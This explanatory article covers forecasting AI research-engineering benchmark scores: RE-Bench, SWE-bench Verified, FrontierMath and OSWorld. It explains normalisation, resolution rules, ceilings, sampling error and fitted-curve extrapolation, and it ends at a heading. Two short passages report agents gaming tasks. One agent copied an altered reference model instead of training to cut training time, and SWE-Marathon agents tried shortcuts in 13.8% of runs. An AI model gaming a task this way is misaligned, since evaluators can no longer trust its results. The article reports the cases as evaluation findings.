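# Forecasting progress on AI research and engineering benchmarks

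## What research and engineering benchmarks measure, and why their scores are forecast

Research and engineering benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, with a scoring rule, that developers and outside testers use to compare AI systems. The tasks come from the work of people who build software and AI, such as speeding up a training script, fixing a bug in a code library, or reproducing the results of a published paper. Forecasters try to predict the scores mainly because the scores bear on when AI systems could take over AI research.

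One such forecast concerned RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey asked what the best normalised score on the seven tasks would be by 31 December. A score of 0 corresponds to the unmodified starting code and 1 to a solution by human experts. The best AI system at the time scored about 0.6. The median forecast was 1.1, and the actual result was 1.13, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a year later with the survey's organisers.

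Respondents forecast the frontier score, which is the best score that any eligible AI system has reached by a given date. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held it at the end of 2024, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro's score settled the question a year later. The median forecast is the middle answer, with half the respondents expecting a higher score and half a lower one. Sixteen forecasters who answered the same question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a lower joint estimate of 0.933 (*What will be the best normalized score achieved*, 2024).

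A median doesn't show how unsure people were, so the survey also let them add an 80% interval, a range that the respondent believes has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the outcome. Over many questions, it should be near 80% if people judge their own uncertainty well. On RE-Bench, Epoch AI found that 86.6% of 149 valid intervals contained the outcome. Because all 149 were checked against the same outcome, this coverage would suggest that the ranges were slightly too wide, but much less strongly than the same result from 149 separate tests.

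### How RE-Bench works

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, released RE-Bench in November 2024 with a paper by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues. In each task, an agent (a language model inside a program that lets it run commands and edit files) is given starting code with a known level of performance and has to improve on it as far as it can before time runs out. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview with METR's Neev Parikh, the tasks fall into three groups, where the goal is a shorter running time, a lower loss (the error in a model's predictions) or a higher win rate. One task is to optimise a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Another is to fine-tune, or train further, the small language model GPT-2 so that it answers questions.

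Parikh says METR chose the tasks to meet two competing goals. It wanted a low floor, so that a person or an agent would score above zero within a short time, because testers learn nothing when every score is zero. It also wanted a high ceiling, so that nobody would reach the maximum score within an eight-hour session. METR also limited each task to at most eight GPUs and avoided problems whose solutions were widely available online, since a model could recite those solutions from its training data.

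Seconds, losses and win rates do not average, which is why METR normalises them. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents tune the settings of training runs, writes out the calculation for its own tasks, and the same form produces the 0 and the 1 of RE-Bench:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s - b}{r - b}$$

Here *b* is the result of the starting code, *r* the result of the reference solution and *s* the result that the agent hands in. In the RE-Bench task "Optimise LLM Foundry", for example, the agent has to shorten the running time of a fine-tuning script. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the starting script takes 300 seconds, the human reference solution 94 and the agent's solution 47. If every second saved counts equally, the score is 253/206, or about 1.23, because the agent saved 253 seconds and the human saved 206. If equal *ratios* count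 the same, so that going from 100 seconds to 50 counts as much as going from 50 to 25, the formula uses logarithms and the score is about 1.60, nearly 0.4 higher. Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human baseline, which matches the ratio of the two running times (94 to 47) but neither of these normalised scores. The card does not state which scale its evaluators used.

*AgentHPOBench* caps every task score at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for beating the reference. RE-Bench has no such cap, so a frontier score of 1.13 is possible. Estimates of the highest RE-Bench score attainable in practice differ. Epoch AI got 1.82 by averaging the maxima for the seven tasks, which range from 1.25 to 2.53. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used 1.67 when fitting curves to RE-Bench results, and AI Digest told its readers "around 2.0". Some survey respondents forecast scores above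 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects they probably hadn't considered that there was a maximum.

A high score can also come from a trick. Parikh describes an agent that was told to cut training time. Instead of training a model, it copied over an altered version of the reference model, which met the task's criteria. METR had not prompted it to do this.

### People and agents against the clock

METR gave AI agents and human experts the same working time, and the results depended heavily on how long they had. According to Stanford HAI, which publishes the yearly AI Index, the best AI systems of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better with more time. Over eight hours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 scored between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human participants. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Parikh for The Cognitive Revolution, attributed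 this to different ways of working. People get little done in the first two hours because they need time to understand the problem, but then they keep improving. Agents improve the code almost at once and later tend to get stuck in loops.

That was the position at the end of 2024. In 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, given 32 hours in total, passed the median human expert on average across five of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro followed in November, and in February 2026 Google DeepMind reported a score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, still described agents as better than people at two-hour research engineering tasks and worse at eight-hour ones, which was out of date at least for RE-Bench.

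Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines "32 hours" as 16 separate two-hour attempts, of which the best counts. In practice, the testers ran 24 attempts, drew many random samples of 16 from them, and took the maximum of each sample, which also gives a margin of error. On one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, they averaged instead, because the agent cannot see its own score and so could not pick out its best attempt. They left out two of the seven tasks because these need internet access. An agent that beats the reference solution "at 32 hours" has therefore shown that one of 16 two-hour attempts went very well. Its score is no evidence that the agent could build on what it learned over 32 hours of work, as a human expert does.

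These details also affect how accurate the 2025 forecast looks. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 rests on five tasks, while the question asked about seven, and Google DeepMind later gave the model a score of 1.04. The forecast of 1.1 is within 0.1 of both. More importantly, Gemini 3 Pro may not have been the best system at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had run them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table of pass-or-fail results from METR's own runs, offers some indirect evidence for Opus 4.5 but not for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 averages 0.62 there, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both average 0.35. If Opus 4.5 was also ahead on the normalised score, the median respondent guessed too low.

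The same table lists Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at 0.97. RE-Bench therefore has almost no room left for later models when scored as pass or fail, but it still has some on the normalised scale, since 1.27 is well below even the lowest estimate of the ceiling. Other groups have adopted the format. *Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026) ran seven frontier models on 36 tasks from a collection called AutoLab. Each task has a deliberately weak starting solution, an expert's reference solution and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours.

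### The other main types of benchmark

**Fixing bugs in real code.** SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The agent has to change the code to fix the bug, and tests it cannot see check whether the fix works. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. In February 2026, four leading models from three companies scored between 79.6% and 80.8% in Google DeepMind's comparison. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the top systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. The ceiling is below 100% because some of the problems are faulty. Epoch AI lists a best score of 83% on its page of model results, where scores tend to be lower than those developers report (76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against Google DeepMind's 80.6%).

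**Machine-learning competitions.** MLE-bench draws on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given set of data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists it as a test of machine-learning engineering, alongside SWE-bench for software engineering and RE-Bench for work closer to frontier research. Because people entered the same competitions, an agent's entry can be compared with theirs.

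**Reproducing papers.** In PaperBench, which OpenAI built, agents have to replicate papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, from scratch. No single number, such as running time, measures full replication, so graders use detailed marking schemes that the papers' authors helped write. The 12 tasks in RExBench require agents to extend published papers and their code, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Neither MLE-bench nor PaperBench is among the sixteen benchmarks on which Google DeepMind compared models in February 2026. A forecasting question about a benchmark that developers do not routinely report may have no new score to resolve it.

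**Hard programming problems.** LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from programming contests, including the International Olympiad in Informatics. It rates models in Elo points, as chess players are rated, and only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2887 in February 2026, up from 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier. Under the usual Elo formula, a 448-point gap means the stronger side wins about 93% of contests. The benchmark was not saturated then, because an Elo scale has no fixed top and models were still this far apart.

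**Task suites timed on humans.** For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on RE-Bench, a second collection called HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks. From these times and a model's successes and failures, they derive its time horizon, the length of task, in minutes or hours of human work, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the steps. The time horizon has no built-in maximum, but the suite limits how high a horizon can be measured. Once a model passes nearly every task, as Claude Opus 4.6 does on the RE-Bench part, the remaining tasks can establish only a lower limit for its horizon.

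Newer suites use far longer tasks to delay saturation. For *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler or porting the cluster-management program Kubernetes to another programming language. They ran 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each task, and none completed more than 30% of its attempts, so the benchmark was far from saturated as of June 2026. In 13.8% of the runs, the agents tried a shortcut around the intended work, much like the agent that Parikh described.

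### Why anyone forecasts the scores

If AI systems could do AI research, each generation could help build the next, and progress might speed up a great deal. Both people who expect this and people who doubt it want early evidence. Parikh calls skill at AI research an early warning signal for other abilities, because a model that has it could probably improve itself. The 2025 survey's organisers chose RE-Bench for similar reasons. Forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research, and the organisers considered the benchmark one of the best current indicators.

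Benchmarks are also convenient to forecast. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* groups RE-Bench with tasks that a program can check. The score is a number, available on a known date, and nobody has to debate the quality of the research. But much real research can't be checked this way, and Epoch AI warns that a high RE-Bench score does not imply that AI research as a whole can run without people.

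Developers have tied safety commitments to this kind of evidence. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, at version 3.1 since April 2026, defines levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Under the definition in the Gemini 3 Pro report, a model reaches one of these levels when it could take over all the work of any Google team that tries to make AI more capable, at about the same cost. The company's testers use RE-Bench to judge how near a model is to that level. They argue in the same report that RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress by much. They do not draw the reverse conclusion, that a model with a good score would speed up progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 and remained below the "alert threshold" that would prompt a closer look, though the model card does not include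 a number for that threshold.

Under this procedure, Google DeepMind tests its models at regular intervals and assumes that if the current model stays below the alert threshold, no model built before the next round of tests will reach the dangerous level itself. That assumption holds only if scores don't rise too fast between tests, so the choice of interval and threshold depends on a forecast of how fast they will rise. Gemini's average score on RE-Bench rose from 1.04 to 1.27 in about three months.

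Anthropic defines its own threshold by the pace of progress rather than by a task. Its policy, as quoted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, refers to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". No benchmark measures that directly, so a company that wants safeguards ready before progress reaches that pace has to plan from indirect signs. Forecasts of benchmark scores are among the few such signs that include a date.

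### A score, a date or an effect in the world

Forecasts in this field predict three different things, and a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another.

Some forecasts are of the score a benchmark will reach by a given date. Examples are the survey question about RE-Bench and Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025). On the Metaculus question, ten forecasters gave a median of 94.2% for the end of that year, with the middle half of their probability between about 90% and 97%. The outcome was 80.9%, far below that range. Forecasts of this kind can also be made by fitting a curve, as Pimpale and colleagues did when they projected a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench for January 2026.

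Other forecasts predict when a benchmark will reach a given score. Metaculus also asked when an AI system would first reach 1.5 on RE-Bench with a time budget of 8 to 32 hours, and a 2025 snapshot of the site shows an estimate of 7 January 2027. In principle this is the same curve with the axes swapped, but the errors behave differently. Where scores are climbing steeply, an error of 0.1 in the score shifts the date by weeks; near the ceiling, where progress flattens, the same error can shift it by a year or more. Forecasters also have to estimate the ceiling, because a score of 1.5 is about 90% of the way to a ceiling of 1.67 but only 82% of the way to one of 1.82, and a target above the true ceiling will never be reached.

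The third thing is an effect in the world inferred from measured progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* makes such an inference for the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very rapidly. The group found that real progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the rapid phase would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the group moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This forecast relies both on extrapolating a trend and on a claim about how AI systems at a given level would affect the speed of research. Later benchmark scores cannot show whether that claim was right.

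The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters raised their estimate to 18%. Even assuming this level of skill, which no benchmark had yet shown, they thought such an acceleration probably would not happen.

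## Fixing the question: which systems, which tasks, whose measurement

Two people can agree to forecast "the best RE-Bench score by 31 December" and still settle the question differently. They might disagree about whether to count a run that was too expensive, or a result that covers only some of the tasks. The organisers of the AI Digest survey ran into most of these problems in 2025, and their rules for 2026 are more detailed.

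### Which systems count

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, copied the survey's questions and their rules. *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* allowed any AI system, with any tools and any scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts), provided that it had no systematic advantage over the human experts, such as internet access that they lacked, and that its computing cost no more than the wages of a person doing the same task to the same level. The organisers could lower or disqualify a score if a model had done much better because the tasks were in its training data.

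PASS@k is a common technique in which a model makes *k* attempts, a program grades them all, and only the best one counts. The survey allowed this on RE-Bench because the human experts could also see their running time or loss as they worked. It did not allow PASS@k on SWE-bench Verified because a programmer fixing a real bug has no access to the hidden tests.

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, give the costs behind the starting score on RE-Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 by making 128 half-hour attempts at each task, for about $1,300. The median expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, for about $1,500, and the organisers accepted Claude's run as cheaper than human work. The attempts total 64 hours per task, but the rules limit only cost, not working time.

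The spending limit rises with the score because people also need more time or more attempts to do better. The best of eight expert sessions reached 1.27, and the eight together cost about $10,000, so a system that scored 1.27 could apparently spend about that much. However, experts at the 90th percentile reached 1.22 in a single eight-hour session, and Binksmith and colleagues note that hiring such people might be a cheaper way to get a high score. The limit for a top score could therefore be far lower than $10,000, depending on which experts' costs are used to set it.

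Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* reproduces the procedure the organisers wrote out for 2026 to limit how much computing an AI system may use. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems, and having people solve them would cost $100 for the cheapest, $200 for the next, and so on up to $1,000. If an AI system solves four of the ten, the limit includes the combined cost of the four cheapest, which is $1,000. Each of the six unsolved problems adds $400, the highest cost among those four, or $2,400 in total. The system is therefore allowed up to $3,400 of computing across the whole benchmark.

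Other question writers let a model use any amount of computing, as in Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*. A very expensive run could settle that question and still be ineligible for the survey.

### Whose measurement counts

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI built it, but OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at its core. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems and can see the solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI holds back. Both organisations test models on the benchmark, and their results can differ widely.

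When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Dataconomy (2025) says the gap may be due to a different test set-up or a different version of o3. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computation to answer. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 is now 18.7%. The survey gave its respondents a figure of 24%, the organisers' guess at what o3 would score within their spending limit.

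The question resolved at 40.7%, the frontier score at the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's own runs. That was 22 points above the score Epoch AI measured for o3. The survey's starting point of 24%, however, came from OpenAI, which had tested o3 under different conditions. A forecaster who correctly expected a 22-point gain and added it to 24% would have answered 46% and looked too optimistic.

Traders commenting on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* disagreed about which scores matter. OpenAI had reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini. One trader described this as more than double Epoch AI's figure and thought scores were useful only for comparing models tested in the same way. Another replied that what matters is the whole system, including its scaffold and computing budget, because that is what people will use. Both views are reasonable, but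 they suit different questions. A forecaster who wants to know how fast models improve needs scores from one tester using one set-up throughout. The highest credible score is more informative about what AI systems can do at their best.

Even a single tester's results can shift when its test setup changes. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified and raised its token limits (how much text a model may read and write during a run). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that model performance then improved "significantly". If a forecasting question names only "Epoch AI's score", this improvement would count as AI progress.

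### What the starting value is

Epoch AI lists the starting value for SWE-bench Verified as 55%, or 71.7% after OpenAI announced o3. Binksmith and colleagues exclude the 71.7% because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and they put the best eligible score at 62% by the end of December. The score was 80.9% at the end of the following year, so the gain was 26 points from 55%, 19 from 62%, or 9 from 71.7%.

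The scenario *AI 2027* shows how much the choice of starting score matters. According to AI Futures Project, it started from 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The best actual score was 74.5%, which is a gain of only 2.5 points from 72% but 12.5 points from 62%, close to the predicted 13. The forecast of 85% was wrong either way, but much of the error may have come from the starting score rather than the expected rate of progress.

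Organisers can also miss an existing result. For Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, the survey gave a starting score of 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but the organisers did not know this while the survey was open. The final score was 82%, so about a fifth of the apparent rise had happened before the forecasts began.

### Which version of the tasks counts

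OSWorld tests whether an agent can do everyday jobs on a Linux computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. It had 369 tasks when the survey began, and students could complete 72.4% of them. On 28 July 2025, halfway through the forecast year, its maintainers at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab published *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). About ten people had spent two months fixing over 300 reported problems. Websites had changed, some instructions were ambiguous, and some grading programs rejected correct work. The maintainers called the result an "in-place upgrade", meaning the new tasks replaced the old ones at the same address.

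XLANG Lab reports that it mostly changed the grading programs and tried to leave the tasks alone. Epoch AI later reviewed the benchmark and describes larger changes, with most task instructions reworded and further edits to about 10% of them since. In addition, about 10% of the tasks rely on live websites, so their difficulty can change even when nobody edits them.

Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* compared individual models' scores on the old and new versions of OSWorld. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from at most 28% on the old tasks to nearly 36% on the new ones, while an OpenAI agent fell from 36% to about 31%. There is therefore no simple way to convert scores from one version to the other. Differences in testing may explain part of these changes, since XLANG Lab ran the models itself for the new version, while OpenAI had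 reported its own score for the old one.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who decided how the survey's questions resolved, wrote in the same comments that the original tasks should count. If the maintainers had no score for them, he planned to estimate one or annul the question. By the end of the year the leaderboard showed the revised tasks by default, and traders concluded that results on those counted. Epoch AI first reported a final score of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6% without giving a reason. One possible reason, based on the comments, is that the leaderboard's default view listed only models working on their own, so a reader could overlook agent systems with higher scores. The change moved the result from six points below the students' score to just above it, although the students had worked on the original tasks.

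Organisers can prepare for a benchmark revision in several ways. For Cybench, they fixed the tasks to the 40 published in August 2024. That works only as long as someone still runs the old version, which was the problem with OSWorld. For FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, the 2026 rules switch to a new version if it has "comparable difficulty". The organisers soon needed that clause, when a revision on 12 June 2026, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected twelve problems and removed seven.

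Removing problems can raise a score even if no model improves. Before Epoch AI removed seven of the 48 private problems, a trader on Manifold put the best score at 20 solved, or 42%. If none of those 20 were among the seven removed, the same solutions would now score 20 of 41, or 49%. Publishing a revision as a new benchmark with its own name keeps people from confusing its scores with those of the original. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for computer use.

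### When testers run only part of the benchmark

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13, which settled the RE-Bench question, is an average over only five of the seven tasks. Those five scores add up to 5.65, so if the model had scored zero on the other two, its seven-task average would have been 5.65/7, or 0.81. The average could have been as high as 1.53 if the missing tasks were the two with the largest maxima in Epoch AI's list, 2.53 and 2.51, and the model had reached both. Both extremes are unlikely.

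The same calculation gives a narrower range when few tasks are missing. A trader on the matching SWE-bench Verified market pointed out that OpenAI reported scores on 477 of the 500 problems. A score of 80% on those 477 would mean a score between 76% and 81% on all 500. Most OSWorld testers leave out eight of the 369 tasks because those eight need Google Drive, but this can shift a score by only about two points.

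Untested models are harder to allow for, because there is no upper limit on what they would have scored. The 2026 rules deal with one common reason for missing results, the delay between a model's release and its evaluation. If a company releases a model in 2026 and someone tests it after the year ends, the resolver may include the result, as long as the model had no unfair help, such as a scaffold that did not exist in 2026.

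That leaves a lot to the resolver's judgement. The 2026 rules name Lifland as the final judge. In 2025 he made these decisions and also chose how to score the forecasts, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

### The highest possible score

Epoch AI treats 1.82 as the theoretical maximum score on RE-Bench. This is the average of the maximum scores on the seven tasks, which are 1.36, 2.53, 1.25, 1.81, 2.51, 1.8 and 1.48.

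Binksmith and colleagues instead describe the task estimates in the survey materials as what a person could reach with a week of work. They put the average at 1.5 to 1.8 within a week and around 2.0 with no time limit. If Epoch AI took its maxima from those estimates, a forecast of 1.9 is very optimistic but not impossible. Pimpale and colleagues assumed 1.67, which is within the one-week range.

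The ceiling also changes when testers leave tasks out. If they run only five of the seven, it lies between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which five. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 was therefore between 56% and 73% of the way from the starting code to the ceiling.

Faulty problems keep the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified scores below 100%. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the problems it audited, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

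### Small task sets and the "best score so far"

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, asked for forecasts of AI performance on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%, well above the median expert's forecast for 2026. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 solved five problems in a set of only 15, so each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

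If we treat the 15 problems as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{15}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 points, where *p* is the share solved and *n* the number of problems. A 95% confidence interval for the share of such problems that GPT-5.2 could solve runs from about 15% to 58%. The model was very probably better than its predecessors, but the score gives only a rough idea of how good it was. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks, which reduces the standard error to about two points. Even there, the top two models scored 24.0% and 23.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

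Sampling error would not matter if the question were only about those 15 problems, since five correct answers out of 15 is the exact result. But LiveCodeBench Pro gets new problem sets over time, and the question was about the best accuracy on any of them. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore announced that the question would resolve to at least 33%, even if later sets were harder and scores fell.

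A rule that counts the best score so far works this way on any benchmark. If model *i* has a true success rate *aᵢ* and its measured score includes some luck *eᵢ*, the frontier score at time *t* is

$$R_t = \max_{i \text{ tested by } t} (a_i + e_i)$$

If a question uses the highest score reported so far, a new test can raise that score but never lower it. Unlucky low scores stop mattering once another model does better, but a score inflated by luck stands until a model beats it. On RE-Bench, for instance, Google DeepMind's later figure of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro would not replace the earlier 1.13.

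When a benchmark has few problems, the best score among many models can be well above their average, even if all the models are equally good. Suppose ten models each have a 20% chance of solving any one of 15 problems, independently of each other. Each model solves three on average, but the best of the ten averages 5.5, a score of 37%, and there is an 83% chance that at least one solves five or more. With 480 problems, the best of the ten would average only about 23%. Real models often succeed on the same problems, which makes the effect smaller, but a forecaster who ignores it will tend to underestimate the top score on small benchmarks that many companies use.

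### A checklist before forecasting

A forecaster should be able to fill in each of these before choosing a number:

- the most a system may spend, and whether it may submit several attempts for grading
- the organisation whose runs count, the set-up it uses, and who decides if it publishes nothing
- a starting score from the same organisation and set-up, with its date
- the version of the tasks, and what happens if the maintainers change them
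- how many tasks a result must cover, and how late a test may come
- the ceiling, and the working time it assumes
- the number of tasks, and how many points one task is worth
- whether a later, lower result can replace the best one

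## Extrapolating benchmark scores with fitted curves

Forecasters can plot past frontier scores against time, fit a curve and extend it to the target date. A straight line may work for a few months, but it eventually passes 100%. Forecasters therefore usually fit a logistic curve, or sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts almost flat, climbs steeply through the middle and flattens again near the top.

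Scores tend to follow this shape because a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. Weak models solve only the easiest few. As models improve, they begin to solve the tasks of middling difficulty, which make up most of the benchmark, and the score climbs fast until only the hardest tasks are left. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that published scores roughly follow this curve, both over time and as companies use more computation for training.

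### The formula and its errors

The logistic curve gives the score *p*, as a fraction between 0 and 1, at time *t* in years:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

The constant *a* sets the score at the starting date and *b* the speed of growth. Rearranging the formula turns the S into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bt$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. It is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%, so each further unit adds fewer percentage points.

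Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a best score of 35%, which rises by 1.5 log-odds units a year. A score of 35% has log-odds of −0.62, so a year later the log-odds are 0.88, which is a score of 71%. If the true rate is 0.5 lower or higher than forecast, the score will be 59% or 80%, a spread of 21 points. If the benchmark starts at 80% instead, the same growth takes it to 95%, and the same error in the rate gives a range of only 92% to 97%. A forecast for a nearly saturated benchmark can therefore land within about three points of the outcome even if the forecaster was badly wrong about the rate.

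Rates also differ a lot between benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gained about 1.2 log-odds units in the year (from 55% to 80.9%), while Cybench and OSWorld each gained about 2.1, based on the starting and final scores that Epoch AI lists for the 2025 survey. A forecaster therefore can't simply apply an older benchmark's rate to a new one that has no history.

A few past scores may not help much either if they are all low. On a benchmark of 100 problems, solving two instead of one raises the log-odds from −4.6 to −3.9. At 1.5 units a year, that one extra problem looks like almost six months of progress. Ho and colleagues cite David Owen's finding that forecasts are especially hard before the steep part of the curve begins.

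### What the ceiling changes

The formula above assumes that a perfect score is possible. If broken tasks hold the ceiling at some lower value *L*, the curve becomes

$$p(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Suppose the score on a benchmark was 35% a year ago and is 71% today. Curves with ceilings of 100% and 90% can both pass through these scores, but they predict 92% and 86% respectively for next year. The forecaster can't tell from the two scores which ceiling is right, and has to estimate it another way, for example by checking a sample of the tasks for faults.

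When a score is near the ceiling, the forecast depends more on the ceiling than on the growth rate. From a score of 80%, growth of 1.5 units leads to 95% if the ceiling is 100%, but to 88% if the ceiling is 90%. With the lower ceiling, an error of 0.5 units in the growth changes the forecast by less than two percentage points.

### Earlier work: from training compute to general ability

Early extrapolations mostly predicted scores from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, instead of from dates. Pimpale and colleagues trace this approach back to Lukas Finnveden, who in 2020 used results from OpenAI's GPT-3 to project how later models would do on language tests. In 2024 Owen fitted scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that compute predicted the average over many tasks but not the score on any single one. Scores on some BIG-Bench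 tasks seemed to jump suddenly, in ways no smooth curve would have predicted. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps depend heavily on how the tasks are graded, and that a different grading rule can make the same progress look smooth.

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) looked for a common factor behind models' benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for around 80% of the variation. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore usually does well on the others, and a single number can summarize much of its performance. However, placing a new family of models on this scale requires running several benchmarks on it first.

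### Forecasting in one step or two

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues at the research programme MATS and the AI testing group Apollo Research compared six ways of using these ideas to predict frontier performance. Most earlier work had predicted the performance of the average model.

Their one-step methods go straight from an input *x* to the benchmark score *y*:

$$y = \sigma(ax + b)$$

Here σ is the logistic curve, and *x* is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute. The compute figure is adjusted for models that companies train for unusually long to make them cheaper to run. The fit uses only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or model trained with less compute) had outscored.

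The two-step methods first predict a measure of general ability, *z*, and then turn it into a score:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *y* = σ(*ecx* + *ed* + *f*), which is also a logistic curve in *x*. Both methods therefore fit the same kind of curve, but they estimate its slope from different data. The one-step method uses the few frontier models that have been scored on the target benchmark. In the two-step method, frontier models determine how fast ability rises over time (*c*), but all scored models, including weaker ones, help determine how steeply the score rises with ability (*e*).

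They tried two measures for *z*, the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. An Elo rating doesn't require running any benchmarks and, unlike the principal component, can keep rising after all the benchmarks are saturated. But only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a predicted rating for 2026 describes a model only by how far ahead it would be of models from early 2025.

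### The backtest

To choose between the six methods, Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest, which fits a method to older data and checks it on later data. They used 38 models that had both Elo ratings and scores on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of language models. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups and tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups.

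The table gives root-mean-square errors for frontier models. This measure is a kind of average error that gives more weight to large misses. An error of 0.095 corresponds to 9.5 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (one step) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

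Release date followed by the principal component did best. For their actual forecasts, the team used the second-best method, release date followed by Elo, because almost every frontier model had an Elo rating and far fewer had all the benchmark scores. They couldn't have used compute, since most leading developers no longer publish it.

The differences are small given how little data they rest on. Few of the 38 models were on the frontier, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The six leaderboard benchmarks also consist of questions and short exercises, whereas the forecasts were about agents working on code. The backtest gives some support to the two-step method, but an advantage of 0.03 or 0.04 could easily disappear with another set of models.

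### Forecasts for January 2026, and what happened

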